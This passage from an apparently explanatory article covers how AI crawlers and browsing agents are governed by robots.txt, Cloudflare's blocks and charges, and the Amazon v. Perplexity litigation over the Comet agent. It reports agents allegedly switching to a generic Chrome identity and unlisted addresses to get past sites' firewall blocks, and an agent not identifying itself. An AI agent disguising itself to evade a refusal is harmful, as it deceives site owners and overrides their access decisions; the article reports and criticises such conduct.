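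Robots.txt rules are also hard to apply in practice to an agent that sends an ordinary Chrome User-Agent string, because site owners write the rules for specific names and the agent doesn't give its own.

### What the four companies promise

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all accept robots.txt for the crawlers that gather pages for search or training, but they disagree on whether it applies to programs that fetch pages for users.

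| Company | Crawlers | Program that fetches for a user | Does robots.txt apply to that program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | It "may not apply" |
| Google | Googlebot and others | Google-Agent and other user-triggered fetchers | Generally not |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Yes |
| Perplexity | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | Generally not |

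OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply to visits by ChatGPT-User because a person starts them. Until 9 December 2025, however, its documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the programs that site owners could manage through robots.txt. PPC Land credits Pieter Serraris, a marketing consultant, with noticing that OpenAI had cut the list to two crawlers.

Google gives the same reason for its user-triggered fetchers. The category predates AI agents and includes Feedfetcher, which collects news feeds, and Read Aloud, which turns a page into speech. When Google added Google-Agent in March 2026, it extended an exemption meant for small tools to an agent that can operate a whole site.

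Perplexity's policy matches Google's, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

Anthropic lets sites block Claude-User with a robots.txt rule, but warns that this may make them less visible when Claude's users search the web. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* reports that Anthropic clarified on 25 February 2026 that all three of its bots respect robots.txt. Since 30 October, Anthropic has also recognised a general "no AI training" signal, although a rule that names ClaudeBot takes priority.

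Anthropic's promise tells site owners how to refuse its chat fetcher, which might read an airline's baggage page. But Anthropic describes Claude-Agent, which browses from Anthropic's servers, on a separate page that doesn't specify a robots.txt policy, according to Search Engine Journal. Site owners therefore don't know how to refuse Claude-Agent, which might fill in the booking form.

These policies can also produce results that site owners don't intend. Suppose a newspaper disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User to keep OpenAI away. OpenAI honours the rule for OAI-SearchBot and leaves the newspaper out of ChatGPT's search answers, except perhaps as a navigational link. But it may disregard the rule for ChatGPT-User and fetch articles whenever a user's question calls for them.

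### The case for treating an agent as a browser

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) makes the fullest argument for exempting user-directed agents from crawler rules. A crawler visits millions of pages to build a database, whether or not anyone has asked for them. An assistant fetches a page because one person has a question, and Perplexity says the assistant uses the page to answer it without storing the page or training on it. Perplexity argues that if a site may refuse any automated tool that serves a user, it could refuse email clients and web browsers on the same grounds.

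The comparison with browsers is somewhat persuasive. A browser also fetches pages on a person's instructions, and people have long used browsers to block advertisements, enlarge text or have pages read aloud. Few would say that they need the site's permission to do so.

For some disabled people, an agent is more than a convenience. A blind traveller may find an airline's date picker unusable with a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud) but can ask an agent to choose the dates. An airline that blocks all agents shuts out this traveller along with everyone who uses an agent to save time, an accessibility objection that Nottingham records. The airline could make an exception for disabled travellers, but they would then have to reveal a disability to buy a ticket.

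Perplexity also warns of a "two-tiered internet", in which people's access depends on whether an infrastructure company has approved their tools. Someone researching a medical condition could lose access to useful pages if a network misclassified their assistant.

The argument is weaker when an operator reuses a page for other customers, as Chen and colleagues observed. A browser may also keep a copy of a page, but only for its own user. A chat service that shares copies among its customers keeps a small, short-lived version of the database that Perplexity contrasts with its own method.

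### The publishers' case

A publisher funded by advertising offers its articles for free so that readers will see the ads. Lee and Becker argue that an advertisement on a page is a sign that the owner meant a person to see it. If a chat fetcher reads the article and the user reads only a summary, the publisher has paid for the reporting and the server, but nobody has seen the advertisement.

A browser agent causes a different problem. It loads the full page, so advertisements may appear with no person watching. PPC Land points out that such visits distort the counts that publishers and advertisers rely on. An advertiser could pay for views by software.

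The user might still click through to the article, but click-through rates from AI tools fell during 2025, even for publishers with licensing deals, according to TollBit findings reported by Digiday. TollBit monitors bots for publishers and helps them license content.

Agents can also multiply requests. An agent comparing fares can try every date in a month, while a person would tire after a few searches. Galilee, Papper and Galloni report in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that have not changed since an earlier visit. PPC Land cites data from the hosting company Kinsta in which AI bots requested cart pages on WordPress sites 3.75 million times in one day. Neither figure separates agents from crawlers, so they show a burden from bots in general. The reuse that Chen and colleagues observed helps publishers on this point, because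 one fetch can answer several users.

A person with an ad blocker still visits the publisher's site and may subscribe or come back, whereas someone who gets a summary from a chatbot may not remember which newspaper it came from. So although publishers already serve many people who never see an advertisement, the comparison with ad blockers is not a complete answer to the advertising argument.

Agent makers judge a request by who asked for the page, while publishers judge it by what they get in return. The publishers' case is therefore strong for a news article but weak for a shop. An airline, for example, earns its money when the traveller buys a ticket, whether the traveller or an agent looks at the page.

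### Cloudflare and Perplexity

These arguments came to a head in August 2025. Some of Cloudflare's customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and set firewall rules against both PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, yet found that Perplexity could still describe their pages. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, tested the complaint as follows:

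1. They bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody had publicised.
2. They barred all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared programs at the firewall.
3. They asked Perplexity questions about the sites.

Perplexity answered with details of the content. According to Corral and colleagues, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared fetcher, requests came from a client that looked like Chrome on a Mac, using addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare estimated that this undeclared client made 3 to 6 million requests a day across Cloudflare's network, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared fetcher.

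In the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped. It also stopped when the robots.txt rule was replaced with a block page. OpenAI dropped its robots.txt commitment for ChatGPT-User four months later, so these results are no guide to how it behaves now.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken an assistant answering users' questions for a crawler. It said the 3 to 6 million requests came from Browserbase, which has many other customers. Perplexity put its own use of Browserbase at fewer than 45,000 requests a day, which would be at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare had counted. It also accused Cloudflare of wanting publicity and of not explaining its methods.

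Perplexity's reply on the first point has some merit. The researchers typed in questions, so the fetches that followed were for a user, and the companies disagree about whether robots.txt covers such fetches. The reply about Browserbase, if correct, undermines the estimate of daily traffic. It does much less to explain the test results, because the domains were new and unpublicised, so other Browserbase customers had little reason to visit them.

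Daring Fireball (2025) pointed out that Perplexity didn't address a more serious charge, that it switched to a false, generic browser identity after a site refused its declared one. That conduct is hard to defend even if an agent should be treated as a browser. A site that blocks a visitor with a firewall rule has refused it outright, and a person's browser doesn't change its user agent and IP address to get around a refusal.

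Signatures would have settled only part of this argument. If Browserbase had signed all its customers' requests with one key, Cloudflare could have traced them to Browserbase but not to Perplexity.

### What sites tell agents in robots.txt

Most sites have no rule against even GPTBot, the best-known AI crawler. The web research firm Piperic examined 71.5 million live sites in November 2026 and found that 4.8% disallowed it, according to Lahore Times' *One Cloudflare Switch Hides 2.5m Websites From ChatGPT and Baidu* (2026). On 71% of those sites, the list of banned crawlers was identical to one that Cloudflare inserts when an owner turns on a setting. That list of 32 crawlers includes the one used by the Chinese search engine Baidu, so some owners may be disallowing search engines without knowing it.

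Some publishers set different rules for bots with different purposes. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn bars the main training crawlers but explains in its file that search, answer and link-preview bots may visit.

Rules against chat fetchers seem to be more common among the sites that TollBit studies. In the first half of 2026, 26% of its North American sites disallowed Claude-User and 26% disallowed Perplexity-User. In Europe, the figures were 9% and 13%, respectively. These percentages can't be compared directly with Piperic's, because Piperic counted tens of millions of sites of every kind.

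TollBit also measures how often bots reach pages that a site has disallowed:

| Period | Sites | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | TollBit's network | 30% of all AI bot scrapes bypassed robots.txt; for ChatGPT-User, 42% |
| First half of 2026 | European sites | About 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed pages |

The 30% figure is a share of scrapes by all AI bots, while the 15% figure covers only page fetchers at European sites, so the apparent fall doesn't mean that bots became more compliant. ChatGPT-User was still reaching disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it.

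TollBit counts every visit to a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the operator never promised to follow the rule. Its figures for ChatGPT-User therefore reflect disagreement about whether the rule applies as much as violations of it, though most of the fourth quarter came before OpenAI changed its documentation. PPC Land adds that no bypass is counted for a fetcher that no site's rules name, so a low count for a new agent may only mean that few site owners have heard of it.

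The trade body IAB Australia concluded in July 2026 that robots.txt is not a reliable control for live agents. That conclusion is fair, since two of the largest operators have announced that their fetchers may ignore the file.

### Cloudflare's blocks, signals and charges

Site owners who want to do more than make a request have to block bots, and Cloudflare has done this by default for many of them since 15 September 2026. On new domains, it blocks Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements and allows Search bots everywhere. The same defaults apply to existing customers on free plans who had not chosen their own settings, according to Gulf News' *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*. Owners can change these defaults.

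Cloudflare had also planned in July to block crawlers that serve both search and training, such as Googlebot, wherever an owner had refused training. On the day the defaults took effect, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation, shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that sites could refuse training and remain in search results. For agents, by contrast, PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* notes that owners can only block them, since no directive exists for asking an agent to limit itself, and that the block affects the tools people use to compare products.

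The rule applies to pages that show advertisements, whatever the page is for. For example, if a small airline joined Cloudflare in October and showed a hotel advertisement beside its fares, its site would turn away customers' agents until someone changed the setting.

The default also applies only to agents that Cloudflare recognises. Cloudflare missed six of the seven that Wang and colleagues tested, although that was before it launched Precursor, a system that watches a visitor's behaviour throughout a session. An agent that signs its requests is the easiest to recognise and therefore to block, while one that runs on the user's laptop and looks like Chrome may read the same page freely. The default therefore gives agent operators a reason not to sign requests for pages with advertisements.

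Cloudflare is also testing a signal that states what a visitor may do with a page. It adds the signal to the robots.txt files that it manages for customers:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference
Allow: /
```

| Value | What the owner permits |
|---|---|
| `use=immediate` | Interact with the page, but store and reuse nothing |
| `use=reference` | Index the page, quote excerpts and link back |
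| `use=full` | Summarise and reproduce the page |

The booking assistant fits `immediate` well, because it needs the fare only long enough to buy the ticket. A chat fetcher is harder to classify because it stores nothing, if it works as Perplexity describes, but summarises the page for the user, which falls under `full`. That classification could be a problem for its operator, because Cloudflare denies Verified status to bots that reproduce content in full.

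The signal, like everything else in robots.txt, is a preference that a visitor can ignore. Cloudflare can put pressure on bots to comply because it requires Verified bots to obey the file. A strict reading of that requirement conflicts with the exemptions OpenAI and Google claim for their fetchers.

Cloudflare now writes robots.txt for its customers by default from three settings. Manic (2026) points out in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* that these settings cannot express a separate policy for each crawler. An owner who wants to admit one company's fetcher and refuse another's has to write the rules by hand.

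Sites can charge for access instead of refusing it. In 2025 Cloudflare let sites demand a payment for each crawl. It has since replaced this with Pay Per Use, which pays a site when its content appears in a chatbot's answer, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*. Cloudflare named only two AI partners in the announcement, Ceramic.AI and You.com. The scheme addresses publishers' main complaint better than a block does, because the publisher gets paid and the user still gets the article. It offers little to a shop, which makes its money from sales.

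Publishers that refuse AI visitors can also lose human readers. Researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reports. The decline appeared in data on people's browsing, so fewer bot visits don't fully explain it. But the study concerned crawlers, and blocking agents could have a different effect.

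### Four ways to treat an agent

A site can apply its crawler rules to an agent or treat the agent as the user's own browser. It can also put agents in a separate class with their own limits, as Cloudflare does, or set rules for each action, whatever the type of visitor. The table applies these approaches to four kinds of page.

| Page | Crawler rules | Same as the user's browser | Separate class | Rules for each action |
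|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article with advertisements | The publisher can refuse, and the reader must open the page in person | The agent reads, and nobody sees the advertisement | The publisher can limit, charge or refuse agents without affecting search | No help, because agents and crawlers both just read |
| Fares | Hiding fares from bots loses the sale | The agent can buy, but a scraper can pose as an agent | Agents see fares up to a limit | One search is free, and copying every fare is not |
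| Login | The customer's own agent can't get in | The agent can do everything the customer can | Agents from chosen operators can sign in | Viewing a booking takes less proof than changing an email address |
| Purchase | No sale | A sale, with no evidence that the customer approved it | The same rule for every order | More proof for a larger or riskier order |

The news page example best supports treating agents as a separate class. A publisher that treats them as crawlers must either admit training bots or refuse its own readers' assistants, while treating them as browsers means giving up any claim to payment. With a separate class, the publisher can admit agents on pages for subscribers, who have already paid, and charge or refuse them on pages that depend on advertising. The blind reader still has a strong claim to an exception on the advertising pages, but no current signal lets an agent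 make that claim without disclosing something about its user.

On the fares page, crawler rules defeat the airline's purpose. Even a mild rule can do harm. Some sites use a line called Crawl-delay, which Anthropic supports for its bots, to ask crawlers to wait between requests. A ten-second wait hardly affects a crawler, but it would add more than two minutes to a flight booking that takes an assistant 15 requests. The airline would do better to set a limit for each user, or to queue agents when the site is busy. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe a planned Cloudflare feature that would queue shopping agents this way.

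They also describe a much riskier option, feeding false prices to unwanted bots. If the airline did this and mistook the traveller's assistant for a scraper, the traveller might pass up a good fare or choose a worse flight because of a false price. If the airline refused the request instead, the assistant would at least have a reason to look elsewhere.

Robots.txt is of little use at a login page, because the account holder's permission matters more there than the site's general preference about bots. Help Net Security reports that 8.9% of requests in a sample of traffic from Meta's Muse went to sensitive pages such as logins, carts, payments and forms. Most of these went to forms, which received about eight times as many requests as login pages. A form may be a harmless fare search or a change of address, so a site that judges agents only by the type of page will often be too strict or too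 lax.

Treating the agent exactly like the user's browser is most dangerous here, because a misled agent could change anything on the account. If the site set rules for each action, an OAuth token could limit the agent to looking up a departure time.

When an agent makes a purchase, the airline needs to know what the customer approved, and neither crawler rules nor a general class for agents provides that information. Cloudflare partly accounts for this difference with its separate Transact label. If the airline set rules for each action, it could require mandates and fresh confirmations only for expensive or risky orders.

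Rules for each action also work best when a person and an agent take turns during a session, which Lee and Elmore report happens often. A site that sorts visitors into classes has to notice each switch between them. If the airline instead requires confirmation in a separate banking app for every expensive ticket, it doesn't need to work out who clicked "Buy".

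## Can a site lawfully refuse an agent that its own customer sent?

In the United States, a website can generally block an agent, even one that a customer sent. The harder case is an agent that gets in anyway. Suppose the traveller lets an assistant into an airline account after the airline has told the assistant's maker to stay out. A court then has to decide whether the traveller's permission is enough without the airline's.

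Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over its Comet browser led to the first federal appeals ruling on agents that act for users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. In August 2026 the court sided with Perplexity on anti-hacking law, at least for now, because it found that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The ruling left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service.

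### What Amazon demanded

Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI assistant, which Judge Smith (2026) describes in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon receives requests only from the user's browser.

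*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, gives Amazon's account of events. In August 2025, Amazon detected Comet's assistant in its store, presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant, Perplexity refused, and Amazon set up a block. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the User-Agent text to avoid the block.

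Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Kaba argued in the letter that Amazon needs to recognise agents so that it can restrict any that endanger customers' data or shop badly. For example, Comet didn't offer customers the option of adding a product to an existing delivery.

Identification would also have let Amazon block the assistant entirely, as Smith notes. Perplexity therefore had a strong reason to refuse.

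According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity answered that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. It also accused Amazon of suing because AI agents don't look at the ads in its store.

### Why the trial court sided with Amazon

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

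On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The cost of Amazon employees' work to detect and block Comet met the $5,000 threshold. The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required the company to delete customer data the agents had collected there, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

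Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a website that showed a person's contacts from several social networks in one place. With its users' permission, it had promotional messages sent to their friends through Facebook. Facebook told Power by letter to stop and tried to block it, but Power continued. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power had violated the CFAA by continuing after it received the letter.

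The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The friend's permission doesn't oblige the bank to let that person in. On this reasoning, once the airline has clearly refused the assistant, the traveller's consent isn't enough to authorise its access.

Chesney had indicated at the hearing that the decision was close. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes a description of the trial court's ruling as "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents.

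### Why the appeals court disagreed

The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and threw it out on 4 August. Smith reasoned as follows:

1. Under an earlier Supreme Court decision, to "access" a computer means to enter it.
2. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's servers. The browser on the user's computer does.
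3. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one who enters.
4. The user therefore accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

Under this reasoning, the question of whose permission counts doesn't arise, because Perplexity didn't need Amazon's permission if it never entered Amazon's computers. Smith distinguished *Power Ventures* on the ground that the court there had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had discussed only whether that access was authorised.

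Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and Amazon's reading could have made Comet's users accomplices to a crime for shopping in their own accounts.

The ruling's weak point is its reliance on the route a request takes, which doesn't show who controls the agent. Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the site, and Amazon argued that this made the assistant's actions Perplexity's. Smith left room for that argument by saying that, on different facts, a company might control an agent enough that the company itself would count as entering the site.

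Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but Smith found this too abstract to carry much weight. Its expert listed security risks, but only one involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. An airline seeking an injunction would do better to document actual harm, such as cancelled bookings or exposed passport numbers.

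### The position in December 2026

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit in August to reconsider its ruling, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relied on contract law instead of hacking law. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge indicated at a hearing on 20 November that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable.

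*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The August ruling depended on which computers contact Amazon, so the result could be different if Comet works differently on a phone. No injunction currently bars Comet from Amazon, and the court has not reached a final judgment.

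### Public pages and private accounts

A crawler on public pages raises a different question under the CFAA, for which the main precedent is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of them to employers. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* recounts that LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter saying hiQ was violating the site's user agreement.

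In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ while the case continued. It reasoned that "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can open, because nobody needs authorization to read them. But the trial court later found that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited the scraping, and the case ended with a judgment against hiQ.

The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* treats authorisation as a gate that is either up or down. A login page has such a gate, unlike a public page. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the ruling on Comet depended on who went through the gate.

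One booking can involve both public pages and pages behind a login. While the assistant compares fares that anyone can see, it is in much the same legal position as a crawler. Once it signs in to the traveller's account, the airline's permission matters, and so does where the browser runs.

| Visitor | Page | Closest case | Likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | Public baggage page | hiQ | Probably no violation, even if the airline objects |
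| Local browser agent | Traveller's account | Amazon v. Perplexity | The traveller accesses the account, so the agent's maker probably doesn't violate the Act |
| Remote browser | Traveller's account | Power Ventures | Unsettled, with more risk for the operator once the airline has told it to stop |

These are positions in the Ninth Circuit's territory, and courts elsewhere in the United States need not follow them.

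The remote browser carries more risk because its requests go straight from a company's servers to the site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the same of any agent that doesn't relay its requests through the user's computer. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm alert, advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit.

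That advice discourages identification, because remote browsers are more likely than local agents to sign their requests. An operator that wants to reduce its exposure to the CFAA therefore has a reason to choose the design that gives sites less information. But a local agent's legal protection doesn't depend on leaving its requests unsigned. Comet would probably have won on the same reasoning if it had identified itself, although Amazon could then have blocked it.

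### Terms of service

Smith added in a footnote that the ruling doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its user terms of service. According to Cooley, those terms require agents to identify themselves and allow them only on the public parts of the site. Because customers accept the terms, Amazon can end a session or close an account without going to court if a customer's agent breaks them.

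Amazon took the milder course of blocking Meta's Muse, starting on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. In a popup, Amazon told customers who sent Muse to shop there that an unauthorised agent was violating the terms they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

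Muse browses from Meta's cloud, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Comet would protect Meta less than it protected Perplexity. Amazon kept Muse out without having to test that question in court.

Terms are harder to use against the company behind an agent, which may never have accepted them. Kaba's letter shows one way around this. In 2024 Perplexity had placed orders for customers through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and a company with its own accounts has agreed to the terms that come with them. WSGR Data Advisor mentions several other claims that the ruling leaves open. If the airline sued the travel start-up, it would roughly have to show the following:

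| Claim | What the airline would have to show |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The start-up accepted the airline's terms and broke them |
| Interference with a contract | The start-up knew about the traveller's agreement with the airline and intentionally disrupted it |
| Trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) | The assistant's visits harmed the airline's computers or impaired their use |
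| Circumvention under copyright law | The start-up bypassed a technical barrier that controls access to copyrighted material |

The third claim would be weak against an assistant that makes 15 requests to book one flight. The second claim fits better, because the start-up would know that its product uses accounts governed by terms. But Cooley notes that courts may ask whether a site's terms should override a customer's choice of who acts in their account, and whether such terms are enforceable at all.

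European law also gives a site's terms some force. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a case about a fare-comparison site, the EU's top court held that a company can restrict the use of its data by contract even if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects that data.

Strict terms cost the airline sales, since enforcing them would mean closing the account of someone who wants to buy tickets. If the airline mainly fears that agents will make mistakes, it can let them book but ban them from changing passenger details.

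### What a signature would change

The Comet ruling doesn't discuss cryptographic signatures, but it and *Power Ventures* suggest how they could matter.

A signature makes a refusal easier to enforce. The dispute over Comet began because Amazon couldn't reliably tell the assistant from a person using Chrome. If the start-up signs its requests, the airline can refuse them immediately and show the traveller a message explaining why. Or it can refuse only the requests its terms prohibit, such as a login, and still answer fare searches.

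Signatures also help with notice, mainly from the site to the agent's operator. In *Power Ventures*, it mattered that Facebook had told Power to stop. The domain in a signature helps the airline work out where to send the start-up a clear refusal. The airline could also put the refusal in its response to a signed request, but an automated reply that no employee reads would be weaker evidence of notice than a letter.

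After such a refusal, an operator that dropped its signature and returned posing as Chrome would be in a worse legal position than one that had never signed, because the change would suggest that it understood the refusal and chose to evade it. In *Power Ventures*, the court said that "technological gamesmanship" would not excuse liability once a site had revoked permission. This risk would be greatest for the operator of a remote browser, because under the Comet ruling the maker of a local agent might not count as accessing the site.

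A signature has a narrower use as evidence of who acted. A stored copy of the signed request would help the airline if the start-up blamed an impostor. In the Amazon case, though, nobody disputed that Comet's assistant belonged to Perplexity. The court had to decide whether the user or the company had accessed Amazon in the legal sense, and a company's name on a request can't settle that. The name also can't show that the traveller approved the booking, so the airline needs a delegation proof for that.

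Signing could hurt the maker of a local agent. Suppose the start-up signed every request on its own server to protect its key. The requests would still travel from the traveller's laptop to the airline, but the airline could argue that the start-up controls the agent because it approves each request. Smith left open whether enough control would change the result.

On the other hand, honest signing could make it harder for a site to prove a loss. Amazon counted the hours its staff spent detecting and blocking Comet towards the CFAA's $5,000 minimum loss. A site that can block a signed agent with one rule would have far smaller costs to claim.

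### Disclosure duties and the right to choose an agent

Two well-known disclosure laws protect people rather than websites. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A California law in force since 2019 bans using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

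Neither law requires an agent to identify itself as an agent to a server when it loads a page. The AI Act's duty might apply if the assistant opened a chat with the airline's customer service staff, because it would then be interacting with a person. If the airline wants agents to identify themselves when they use an ordinary booking form, it has to require this in its terms.

Perplexity describes its case as a fight for users' right to choose their own AI. The Ninth Circuit said that an injunction would impair consumer choice, but it considered this only in deciding whether the injunction served the public interest. The court didn't create a right that customers could enforce against a site that blocks their agent.

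European banking law shows what such a right could look like. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank generally has to let a licensed company see a customer's online payment account if the customer agrees. The company must identify itself to the bank with a digital certificate in each session. The bank can't refuse just because it prefers that customers use its own app, but it can deny access if it has evidence of fraud or unauthorised use.

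The directive covers only payment accounts, so it wouldn't help the traveller's assistant at the airline. A similar rule for shops and airlines would settle most of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Perplexity would have to identify its agent, and Amazon would have to let the agent in unless Amazon had a specific reason to refuse. The rule would need a licensing system, and the cost of a licence could keep out small operators like the travel start-up.
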